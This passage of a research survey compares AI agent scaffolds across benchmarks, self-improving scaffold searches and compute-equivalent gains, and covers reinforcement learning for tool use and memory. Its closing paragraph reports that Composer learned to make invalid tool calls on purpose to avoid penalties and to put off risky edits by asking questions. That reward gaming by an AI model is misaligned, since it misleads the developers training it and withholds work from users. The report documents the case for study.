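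A small difference between scaffolds can also come from luck, because the same agent does not solve the same tasks every time. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems that an agent solves by changing a project's code. They cut off internet access because, in early runs, 71 per cent of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix.

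The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the larger and easier part of the benchmark, which had 445 usable tasks. A second figure in a cell is the result of repeating the same run. The Claude row covers the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
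| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. The clearest exception was OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed by 8 to 9 points. The model's responses sometimes hit the output length limit, and OpenCode did not ask it to continue. But on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode was the best scaffold for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It solved 27 tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of those tasks with every scaffold.

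At the median, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13 per cent of the hardest tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold changed the same share. With only 45 tasks, a real difference of about 12 percentage points would go undetected about half the time, and many published gains are smaller than that.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found a similar result under harder conditions, where each test is a chain of related tasks. It ran four models in three scaffolds on 58 chains, and none of the scaffolds raised any model's first-attempt success above its result in mini-SWE-agent. Scaffolds have modest effects in other fields. On drug research tasks, *TxBench-PP* (2026) found that a lean scaffold called Pi beat Claude Code by 4.4 points with the same Claude models, about as much as Pi gained from replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7.

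Scaffolds differ much more in token use than in pass rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Scaffolds matter much more on ARC-AGI-3 than here, probably because the Standard harness removed information that these scaffolds all keep available. A coding agent can reread its work in files, and even mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole conversation until it no longer fits. Liu and Han also cite a study in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when its context held only 20,000 tokens. It seems that a scaffold adds most when a model would otherwise lose information it needs, and that strong models gain little from further additions once the basics are in place.

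### Scaffolds that rewrite their own code

A scaffold is a program, so a coding agent can try to improve its own. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this while the model's weights stay fixed. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks instead:

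1. The search starts an archive with one simple agent, which has a command line and a file editor.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of existing children lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
3. The parent examines records of its own failures, proposes one general improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code.
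4. The software tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents go on to a further 140.
5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step keeps weak agents because some of them lead to better ones later. The line that produced the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the SWE-bench tasks and OpenAI's o3-mini for those in Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran weaker versions of the search.

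| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full search | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench search took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agent it produced performed about as well as OpenHands, an open-source agent that people had built for the same model, which solved 51.0 per cent of the same 200 tasks. The changes the search found were familiar parts of a scaffold, such as editing files by matching exact text instead of replacing them whole, retrying when a solution was empty, and having a model choose among several attempts. Better agents cost more to run. The starting agent was deliberately basic, so a search that began with a good commercial scaffold would have had less to gain.

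When Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 on the 50 tasks used in the search.

Transfer to other models was uneven. The agent from the SWE-bench search raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, and o3-mini's from 23.0 to 33.0. The agent from the Polyglot search added only 1.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot figures hardly support this. Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The SWE-bench agent raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, while the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5.

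People wrote fixed rules for how the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents and which agents it keeps. Later systems have changed how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its scaffold while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that changes them.

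Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, used one model to improve the scaffold of another. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 could read the code, scores and full run records of every earlier attempt, and it typically tried about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. On three text classification tasks, the scaffold it found averaged 48.6 per cent, against 40.9 for the ACE playbook, while adding less than a quarter as much context. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29 to 45 per cent. The median scaffold scored 50.0 per cent when Claude could read the run records and 34.6 when it saw only code and scores. In mathematics, one scaffold raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used.

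### Luck and repeated attempts

When a search tests many scaffolds and keeps the one with the best score, that score tends to be too high, because luck helps decide which scaffold wins. Suppose 40 scaffolds would each solve exactly half of a very large set of tasks. If a search tests each one on 16 tasks, the best will appear to solve about 76 per cent. With 256 tasks, the best will appear to solve about 57 per cent. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports that Hu and Tang found a similar effect in real searches, where the winner's score overstated its later accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and by far less with 256. Luck of this size can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench, because the search tested its best agents on 200 tasks.

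Testing a scaffold on new tasks does not catch every problem. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) points out that a stronger model can write its knowledge of a benchmark into the scaffold, which then helps on new tasks from that benchmark but may fail after small changes. A scaffold can also score higher just by calling the model more often.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used the Meta-Harness method to ask whether better scaffolds let a model solve new tasks or only solve the same ones more reliably. They gave each system many attempts and counted the tasks it solved at least once. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

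1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A scaffold that raises *p* from 5 to 50 per cent adds 45 percentage points on a single attempt. Over 64 independent attempts it adds only about 4, because the chance of at least one success rises from 96 per cent to nearly 100.

The results on predicting criminal charges were similar. On a single attempt, the improved scaffold raised the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, by 25 percentage points. That put it 16 points ahead of a version with six times as many weights that used the original scaffold. After 64 attempts, the small model had solved 56 of 100 tasks with the improved scaffold and 53 with the original, while the larger model had solved 60. With the improved scaffold, the small model solved seven new tasks but failed four that it had solved with the original.

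Where an agent has to gather information, a scaffold can do more. One question in HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several documents, asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold's second search only restated the question, and it never found the page on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for the name it had just found and reached the page 125 times. This extended what the system could do, since it could not get to that fact before. But across HotpotQA's hard questions, the improved scaffolds solved 71 to 73 per cent within 128 attempts, while the original scaffold solved 71 per cent with the same model and 78 per cent with a model four times as large.

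## How large are the gains, and do they compound?

A percentage point means different things on different tests. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent on a hard exam may be a bigger achievement than a rise from 20 to 50 per cent on routine coding tasks. Comparing enhancements therefore requires a common unit, and researchers have most often used the amount of training that would have had the same effect.

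### Training compute as a common unit

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the *compute-equivalent gain* of an enhancement as the factor by which training compute would have to rise to improve the score as much. Estimating it takes four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score, p.
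2. Add the enhancement to the same model and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would have reached p* through ordinary training, without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. An enhancement that adds 7 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(7/10) ≈ 5

so on that test it is worth as much as training with five times the compute.

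Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, not their own experiments. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, which has the same title, puts some of them at a fivefold to twentyfold increase for less than 1 per cent of the training cost. That cost covers only the computing for any extra training, not human labour or the extra computing that some methods need for every answer. AISI's protocol also quotes the fivefold to twentyfold range.

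The survey dates from December 2023. Eleven of its 16 entries used fine-tuning, so they are not gains from fixed weights. The table shows seven of the 16 entries.

| Enhancement | Fine-tuning? | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model that uses a calculator, search and other tools | Yes | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
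| WebGPT, a model that uses a web browser | Yes | Over 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Yes, for the second model | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT, a model that people trained to follow instructions | Yes | Over 3,900 at following instructions | 0.31% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one set of tests | None | 5 to 50 times |
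| Prompting the model to reason step by step | No | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that explores several lines of action | No | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |

Each enhancement that leaves the weights unchanged makes answers several times more expensive. Only three of the five in the survey have an estimated gain, and all three estimates are shaky. Solved examples gave a 26-fold gain on one group of language tests but only about a twofold gain on two others. The figure for step-by-step reasoning rests on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had received too little training for its size. Additional compute therefore improved performance less than it should have, which made the gain from the prompt look larger. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they used newer models.

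The estimate for LATS assumes that GPT-3.5 with LATS beats plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. GPT-3.5 scored 86.9 per cent with LATS, while four papers that tested GPT-4 without a scaffold reported 67, 80, 82 and 87 per cent. Whether LATS closed the whole gap between the two models therefore depends on which GPT-4 score one uses.

### What the unit hides

A compute-equivalent gain can be large because the enhancement is good or because extra training does little on that test. If the score in the example above had risen by only 2 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 7 points would have equalled a 10^3.5-fold increase, or about 3,200 times the compute. On HotpotQA, the test of multi-document questions, Davidson and colleagues estimated the slope from two models. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the compute, and LATS added 39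 points to GPT-3.5, so the estimated gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. They call this estimate very uncertain.

The unit also fails for tasks that a model cannot attempt without a scaffold, such as running experiments on laboratory hardware, and these make up much of what agents do. No amount of pretraining gives a bare model access to the equipment, so the third step cannot be completed.

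In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how much all such enhancements together add to a model over time, so they could judge how dangerous a stolen or openly released model might later become. They needed the gain on an "average task", which they acknowledge is not well defined. They sorted tests into groups such as mathematics, coding and question answering, and scaled down an enhancement's gain if it helped in only some groups. For example, a browser gave a gain of 20 on question answering but seemed to help with only about two-fifths of the kinds of task, so they reduced its gain to 20 × 2/5 = 8. They also acknowledge that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their methods do best.

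They also had to guess how enhancements combine. Two methods that each add a factor of 10 might give 100 together, or barely more than 10 if they fix the same mistakes. Lifland and colleagues arranged five categories of enhancement from the largest gain, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and discounted each one more than the last:

total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

With M = 0.6, their preferred value, two gains of 10 combine to 10 × 10^0.6, or about 40. Their estimates for the five categories in late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The next table applies the formula to these estimates for each value of M they thought defensible, and includes the growth rate they derived from it.

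| M | Combined gain, late 2023 | Growth in the combined gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 times | 4 times |
| 0.45 | 5,700 times | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 46,000 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million times | 40 times |

The total varies by a factor of 2,000 depending on the value guessed for one constant. Most of the total comes from categories that rely on fine-tuning. The other two, prompting and scaffolding, combine to about 440 when M is 0.6. Lifland and colleagues advise against taking the growth rate too seriously, and recommend that later work track scores directly instead of converting them into compute.

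METR (2024) compared successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering. In a simple scaffold, the model solved 5 per cent of the tasks after pretraining alone and about 30 per cent after OpenAI's post-training. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a model that chose among eight proposed actions. These raised the score to 38 per cent, an increase too small to be statistically significant. METR had trained the action-choosing model on 8,947 human ratings, so not all of the 8-point gain came without further training. METR noted that its task selection may have exaggerated differences between agents, and that it tried only some of the known techniques. The result still suggests that most of the improvement came from post-training.

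### One model in many scaffolds, one scaffold with many models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison on current models. It tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of conflicting emails and listings. One model could not run in one of the scaffolds. Each of the other 59 combinations made nine attempts at every task, for 53,100 attempts in all.

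The models' average success rates ranged from 18.8 to 62.5 per cent, while the scaffolds' averages ranged only from 42.9 to 45.2 per cent. Averaging across models hides larger differences between scaffolds, because a scaffold that helps one model may hurt another. For a single model, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 8 points on average, though chance could account for up to about 4 of those points. This difference was 4.2 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17.9 for Meta's Muse Wonder Full.

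*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scaffolds often matter at least as much as models when the models are similarly strong and the tasks are long. It splits the variation in scores into differences between the models' averages, differences between the scaffolds' averages, and the effects of particular pairings of model and scaffold. The next table applies that split to ShellBench success rates, first for the 11 models that ran in every scaffold and then for only the four strongest.

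| Source of variation | All 11 models | Four strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 96% | 15% |
| Scaffold | Under 1% | 47% |
| Particular pairing | 4% | 39% |

Replacing a weak model with a strong one matters far more than any change of scaffold, but among the leading models, which differ by less than 4 points on average, the scaffold matters more. Much of the scaffold effect comes from Claude Code, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7 to 8 points below their averages. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat Sol by about 10 points in Claude Code but trailed it by almost 4 in OpenAI's Codex. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models.

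Some of these differences have little to do with ability. In the restaurant task, the scaffold mostly affected how the model reported its work. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right venue but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because the answer did not name the files it relied on. Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw, another scaffold.

Other comparisons also show that the choice of model matters more than the choice of scaffold across a wide range of models. Liu and Han cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model, and by 16.8 points across 12 models in one scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 54 benchmarks to find the few underlying factors that best explain the scores. The largest factor, which it interprets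 as model capability, accounted for 67.1 per cent of the variation, and the second, which it attributes to the scaffold, accounted for 10.1 per cent. Liu and Han also cite studies with spreads of 23.8 and 27.4 points between scaffolds, but these are hard to interpret. In the second, one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a complete one.

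For a company, it may be fairer to ask what the next version of its model would add. Fable 5.1 more than doubled Fable 5's score on scientific computing tasks in the same scaffold. Upgrades do not always help so much, and the gain can depend on the scaffold. On Liu and Han's 45 hardest coding tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved eight more than the model it replaced (18 percentage points) when both ran in OpenCode, but one or two fewer in mini-SWE-agent.

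### Does a trick keep its value on the next model?

Suppose a scaffold adds 8 points to today's model. The gain it gives later models shows whether it raises the level of capability or makes capability grow faster. If three successive models score 40, 50 and 60 per cent without the scaffold, the gains could follow four patterns.

| What happens | Points added to the three models | Scores with the scaffold |
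|---|---|---|
| Each new model needs the trick less | 8, 4, 1 | 48, 54, 61 |
| The trick keeps its value | 8, 8, 8 | 48, 58, 68 |
| Developers keep finding new tricks of equal size | 8, 16, 24 | 48, 66, 84 |
| Each round of tricks helps to find a larger one | 8, 16, 32 | 48, 66, 92 |

The second row shows a level gain, since scores rise by 10 points per model with or without the scaffold. Only the last row shows a compounding gain, and it looks identical to the row above it until the third model. Pope draws the same distinction between a channel that adds a constant and one that changes the slope.

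Some techniques clearly help newer models less. Lifland and colleagues estimate that step-by-step prompting is worth about 1.5 times the compute on several tasks with newer models, down from over 9 times in the original tests. Part of that drop is because PaLM, which was used in the original tests, was undertrained. Tools also added fewer points to Fable 5.1 than to Fable 5, though partly because the newer model had less room to improve.

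The evidence on whole scaffolds is mixed. METR tried Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvement over its own simpler scaffolds with any of them. By contrast, *Harness Effect* (2026), an anonymous analysis from Synopticon Research, finds that Claude Code added 17.8 points for Sonnet 4 and 35.6 for Opus 4.5 over another scaffold. This result deserves little weight unless someone repeats it, because a poor comparison scaffold would produce the same figures. In ShellBench, Claude Code beat the average of the other four scaffolds by 5.0 points with Sonnet 5.5 and 1.4 with Fable 5.2, but trailed it by 1.7 with Opus 5.5.

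*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds to see whether stronger models' results depended less on the scaffold. On one measure of success they did, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation across scaffolds. When only full marks counted, the correlation was +0.16, which is hard to distinguish from zero with ten models. A scaffold can also keep its lead across models. On *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), Hermes Agent did best with all three models tested, though its lead over another scaffold, nanobot, was 10.3 points with one model and 2.1 with another.

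There may be a limit in principle to how much of a scaffold's benefit can be trained into a new model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to do unaided what a scaffolded model of the same size does. The trained models fell short, though larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also explains the gap mathematically. A network with a fixed number of layers does a limited amount of sequential work before each token, whereas a scaffold that searches can run for as many steps as the problem needs. On a standard but unproved assumption in complexity theory, some searches are beyond any model that writes only a short chain of reasoning. Reminders to check its work are therefore likely to become less useful to a model as models improve, while long searches and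 access to outside information should keep more of their value.

### Do the gains build on each other?

To test for compounding with fixed weights, researchers would have to hold one model constant, improve its scaffold repeatedly and see whether the improvements grow. Liu and Han cite a study that came close, running 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with the same model. Scores did not rise significantly, while token use nearly doubled. The Darwin Gödel Machine did raise scores on a fixed model, but only to about the level of a scaffold that people had already built.

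Lifland and colleagues expect diminishing returns for any one model, although they could not yet observe them in their data. For example, they consider it practically impossible to enhance GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming. Davidson and colleagues similarly suspect that some methods give only a one-time gain. One such method is asking for many answers and submitting the most common one, because there may be no much better way to choose. They expect more from new tools and better agents. The memory experiments described earlier, including Continual Learning Bench, show gains from accumulated experience but have not shown that the rate of improvement rises.

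Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks to measure gains between models. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the average of 14 since September 2024, so there is no clear sign of acceleration on this measure. The index is of little use for measuring the effect of scaffolds alone, because new models also have new weights. Equal steps on its scale also do not necessarily represent equal steps in ability.

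AI systems could also speed up progress by doing AI research. An agent that writes training code or runs experiments may help a developer produce a better model sooner, and that model may help with the next. These gains could compound, but they come through new training runs, so training feedback has a chance to shape each new model. Doing the research doesn't make the original model more capable. A better scaffold could still make today's model a more useful research assistant, so a one-time gain in a deployed system might contribute to faster progress in training.

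### Could a large gain still be waiting?

Existing scaffolds differ little in performance, but a much better one may still be possible. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that deployed models can do much more than people have got them to do. It criticises evaluators such as METR for either missing these abilities, which creates false confidence, or finding them, which helps everyone else use them.

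Past results give the argument some support. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1 per cent of the HumanEval exercises without a scaffold. Later figures for the same model, collected by Lifland and colleagues, are 56.9 per cent with a simple loop of reasoning and action, 68.1 with an agent that reflects on its mistakes, and 86.9 with LATS in October 2023. That brought the model roughly to the level of GPT-4 without a scaffold in seven months, but it took about 80 to 170 times as much computing per answer. METR notes that methods like these assume that an agent can submit several attempts and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks do not allow.

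Better models may also find improvements that people have missed. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), several AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The scaffolds GPT-5.4-mini built for itself raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 compared with no scaffold. On one of the two platforms tested, the gain was 0.31 when stronger models built the scaffolds and 0.17 when GPT-5.4-mini built its own. An older model could therefore improve each time a stronger one comes out. However, the best scaffolds worked partly by turning regularities of the benchmark into fixed rules, so the gain may not carry over to other work. The strongest model available also has no stronger model to build scaffolds for it.

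Bigger models may have more to gain, according to Davidson and colleagues, because some methods work only above a certain size. Step-by-step prompting helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. An idea that failed before could therefore become useful with a new generation of models. However, a commenter on the overhang essay notes that Claude Opus 4 solved 67 per cent of SWE-bench with only a command line, compared with 74 per cent in a fuller set-up. Companies compete to sell better scaffolds, so they are less likely to have all overlooked a simple improvement to ordinary coding work. Overlooked improvements seem more likely for unfamiliar tasks, for which few people have built scaffolds. On ARC-AGI-3, a better way of keeping context added 37 points to Astra's best score.

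Davidson and colleagues and Epoch AI both recommend a *safety buffer*, in which a developer introduces protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Deciding how large to make the buffer is difficult. A buffer of 10 points would cover the difference between the best and worst scaffolds for 10 of the 12 models in ShellBench, but not the difference on ARC-AGI-3.

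## How far does training shape the use of context, memory and tools?

A search tool or a notes file helps only if the model uses it well, and developers now train that skill directly. The billing agent may never have learned its rounding rule in training, but training probably shaped its habit of opening the documentation before it edits the code.

### One training run with three tool calls

During reinforcement learning, the model works in an imitation of the setting where people will use it, with real files, a command line and a search program. Suppose a developer builds thousands of small repair tasks like the billing one, each with hidden tests. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The simplest update, the *policy gradient* in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, compares that reward with the average of the batch. With a mask added for tool results, it is

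change in θ = η (R − b) Σ_t m_t ∇ ln π(y_t | all earlier text)

R is the attempt's reward, b is the average reward and η is the step size. ∇ ln π is the direction to move the weights to make the token y_t more likely after the preceding text. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for all others. The update makes the tokens the model wrote more likely if the attempt's reward was above average and less likely if it was below average.

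The table marks the tokens in one successful attempt, with invented lengths.

| Part of the run | Source | Tokens | Gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and the request | Developer | 400 | No |
| Reasoning, then a search for the rounding rule | Model | 60 | Yes |
| Passage from the documentation | Search program | 500 | No |
| Reasoning, then an edit to the code | Model | 140 | Yes |
| Confirmation that the file has changed | Scaffold | 10 | No |
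| Reasoning, then a command that runs the tests | Model | 40 | Yes |
| Report that all tests passed | Computer | 250 | No |
| Final answer | Model | 60 | Yes |

Only 300 of the 1,460 tokens, about a fifth, receive gradient. To see the gradient's effect, suppose the model begins with a search in 30 per cent of attempts and otherwise edits the code at once, and that the average reward is 0.4. Suppose also that each update acts directly on the two scores behind these probabilities, with a step of size 1, which is far larger than real steps. After a success that began with a search, R − b is 0.6 and the chance of searching rises from 30 to about 50 per cent. After a failure that began with a search, R − b is −0.4 and the chance falls from 30 to about 20 per cent.

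The reward doesn't identify which action led to success, so training reinforces a needless remark in a successful run as much as the decisive edit. Over many runs, needless remarks appear about equally often in successes and failures, so the effects on them roughly cancel out, while useful searches are reinforced overall because they appear more often in successes.

Without the mask, training on a success would also make the model more likely to produce the words of the documentation, as if it had written them itself. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight model to search Wikipedia, both with and without the mask. The model answered 43.1 per cent of questions correctly when trained with the mask and 34.3 per cent when trained without it.

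The masked passage still affects training, because the model writes its edit with the passage in its context. The update teaches the model to respond to such a passage with such an edit, not the passage itself. But if the model copies the rounding rule into its reasoning, the copied words are its own tokens, so training includes them. *R-Search* (2025) does this on purpose, masking the retrieved documents but training on the evidence that the model writes down from them.

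### Training a model to search

Jin and colleagues rewarded their 7-billion-parameter model only when its final answer exactly matched the reference, not for searching well. The model still searched more often as training went on. The table compares its average score on seven sets of questions with those of other methods using models of the same size.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 18.1% |
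| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 10.6% |
| Prompting method that alternates reasoning and search (IRCoT) | 23.9% |
| One search before answering | 30.4% |
| Trained to reason, without search | 27.6% |
| Trained to reason and search | 43.1% |

The training questions came from only two of the seven sets. The trained model beat the single search by roughly 13 points on those two and by about as much on the other five. However, all seven sets consist of factual questions, and all the searches ran over the same copy of Wikipedia, so the other five tested the model on new content within a familiar kind of task.

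### Training a model to write notes and summaries

A note's quality can't be judged until a later step needs it, so most methods reward notes by their later results. In *Mem-α* (2025), an agent reads a series of conversations and inserts, updates or deletes records as it goes. A separate process then answers questions from the finished memory, and its answers help determine the agent's reward. *Memory-R1*, a similar method, also trains the model that reads the records. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that training both models makes the results harder to interpret, because better answers can come from better reading as well as better notes.

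Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, gave a 4-billion-weight model ordinary files as its memory. They trained it on long tasks in online shopping, code repair, web research and building machine learning models. The model's context could not hold a whole task, so the software cleared it from time to time, and the model could then use only what it had saved in its files.

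| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Before training | 17.4% |
| Before training, with the Mem0 memory store | 19.7% |
| Trained with six dedicated memory tools | 25.3% |
| Trained to summarise its context | 48.0% |
| Trained to use files | 54.4% |
| Same, but with no gradient on memory actions | 21.1% |

In the bottom row, the mask also covered the model's reading and writing of memory files, and nearly all of the gain vanished, although the model could still use the files and still earned rewards. More than half of the full gain came from shopping tasks, where success rose from 11.6 to 97.1 per cent. On the other three kinds of task, average success rose from about 19 to 40 per cent. The model also relied on what its notes contained. Success fell by 14.1 points when Luo and colleagues blanked the files the first time the context was cleared, and by 11.5 points when they swapped in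 notes from a different task.

Training also affects the summaries that models write of their own context. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) let coding models compact their context up to three times per task and trained them to write the summaries using the same final reward as the rest of the work. The table gives one model's results on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

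| GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion weights) | Tested without compaction | Tested with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.3% | 50.5% |
| Trained without compaction | 52.5% | 48.2% |
| Trained with compaction, no gradient on summaries | | 54.5% |
| Trained with compaction and on summaries | | 56.0% |

Applying the gradient to the summaries themselves added only 1.5 points here, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, it raised the score from 12.4 to 20.2 per cent. It also made a larger model's summaries grow longer and more detailed during training, whereas they shrank without it. Z.AI has since used the method in training GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

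A summariser can also be a separate model. *SUMONE* (2026) trains one with 2 billion weights, independently of any agent that uses it. The summariser cut the cost of search and coding tasks by 70 per cent and lowered performance by 0.04. Training feedback therefore shaped what the agent read, although the agent took no part in the training.

### From prompt to weights

Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers found that large models solved more problems if the prompt showed or asked for intermediate steps. Developers then trained models by letting them reason at length and rewarding correct final answers, as OpenAI did with o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. According to Jin and colleagues, models trained on outcome rewards alone learned to check and correct their own work.

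In the first table of Search-R1 results, asking a small model to reason in steps lowered its score from 18.1 to 10.6 per cent, while training it to reason raised the score to 27.6 per cent. Format may explain part of the difference, since an exact-match test marks a correct answer wrong if its form doesn't match, and training teaches the form as well as the reasoning.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a similar shift in memory, from pipelines run by prompts, to systems that train a few memory operations, to systems that train all of them. Composer 1.5, a commercial coding model from Cursor, summarises its own context when space runs short. Digital Magazin's *Cursor Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor used reinforcement learning to train the model to do this, and that training after pretraining used more computing power than pretraining did.

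Cursor used prompts to produce training signals for Composer 2.5. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), when the model tries to call a tool that does not exist, the training software inserts a short reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the model's probabilities change. If the reminder raises the chance of choosing a real tool from 60 to 95 per cent, for example, training then moves the model towards 95 per cent without the reminder, so the next version no longer needs it.

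A scaffold's reminders can therefore lose their value because the next model has learned them in training, as some of the declining gains in the previous section suggest. This works for general habits, but training a model on one company's rounding rule would bring little benefit, because few other users need it.

### From users' sessions to new weights

The interval between use and training can be very short. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that lets Cursor release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours:

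1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, such as whether they keep an edit or complain about it.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards and updates the weights.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to catch any decline.
4. If the results are good, it releases that version and starts collecting again.

In a controlled comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, had already learned in this way. Cursor reports over 400 million requests a day, and ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* (2025) gives a turnaround of 1.5 to 2 hours, in which about 25 to 33 million requests would arrive. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions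 and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Fast feedback can also quickly teach a model the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer wrote an invalid tool call. This removed them from the formula's sum, so an invalid call on a hard task was not penalised as an ordinary failure was. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward could not penalise code that Composer had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this when the rate of edits fell, and changed the reward.

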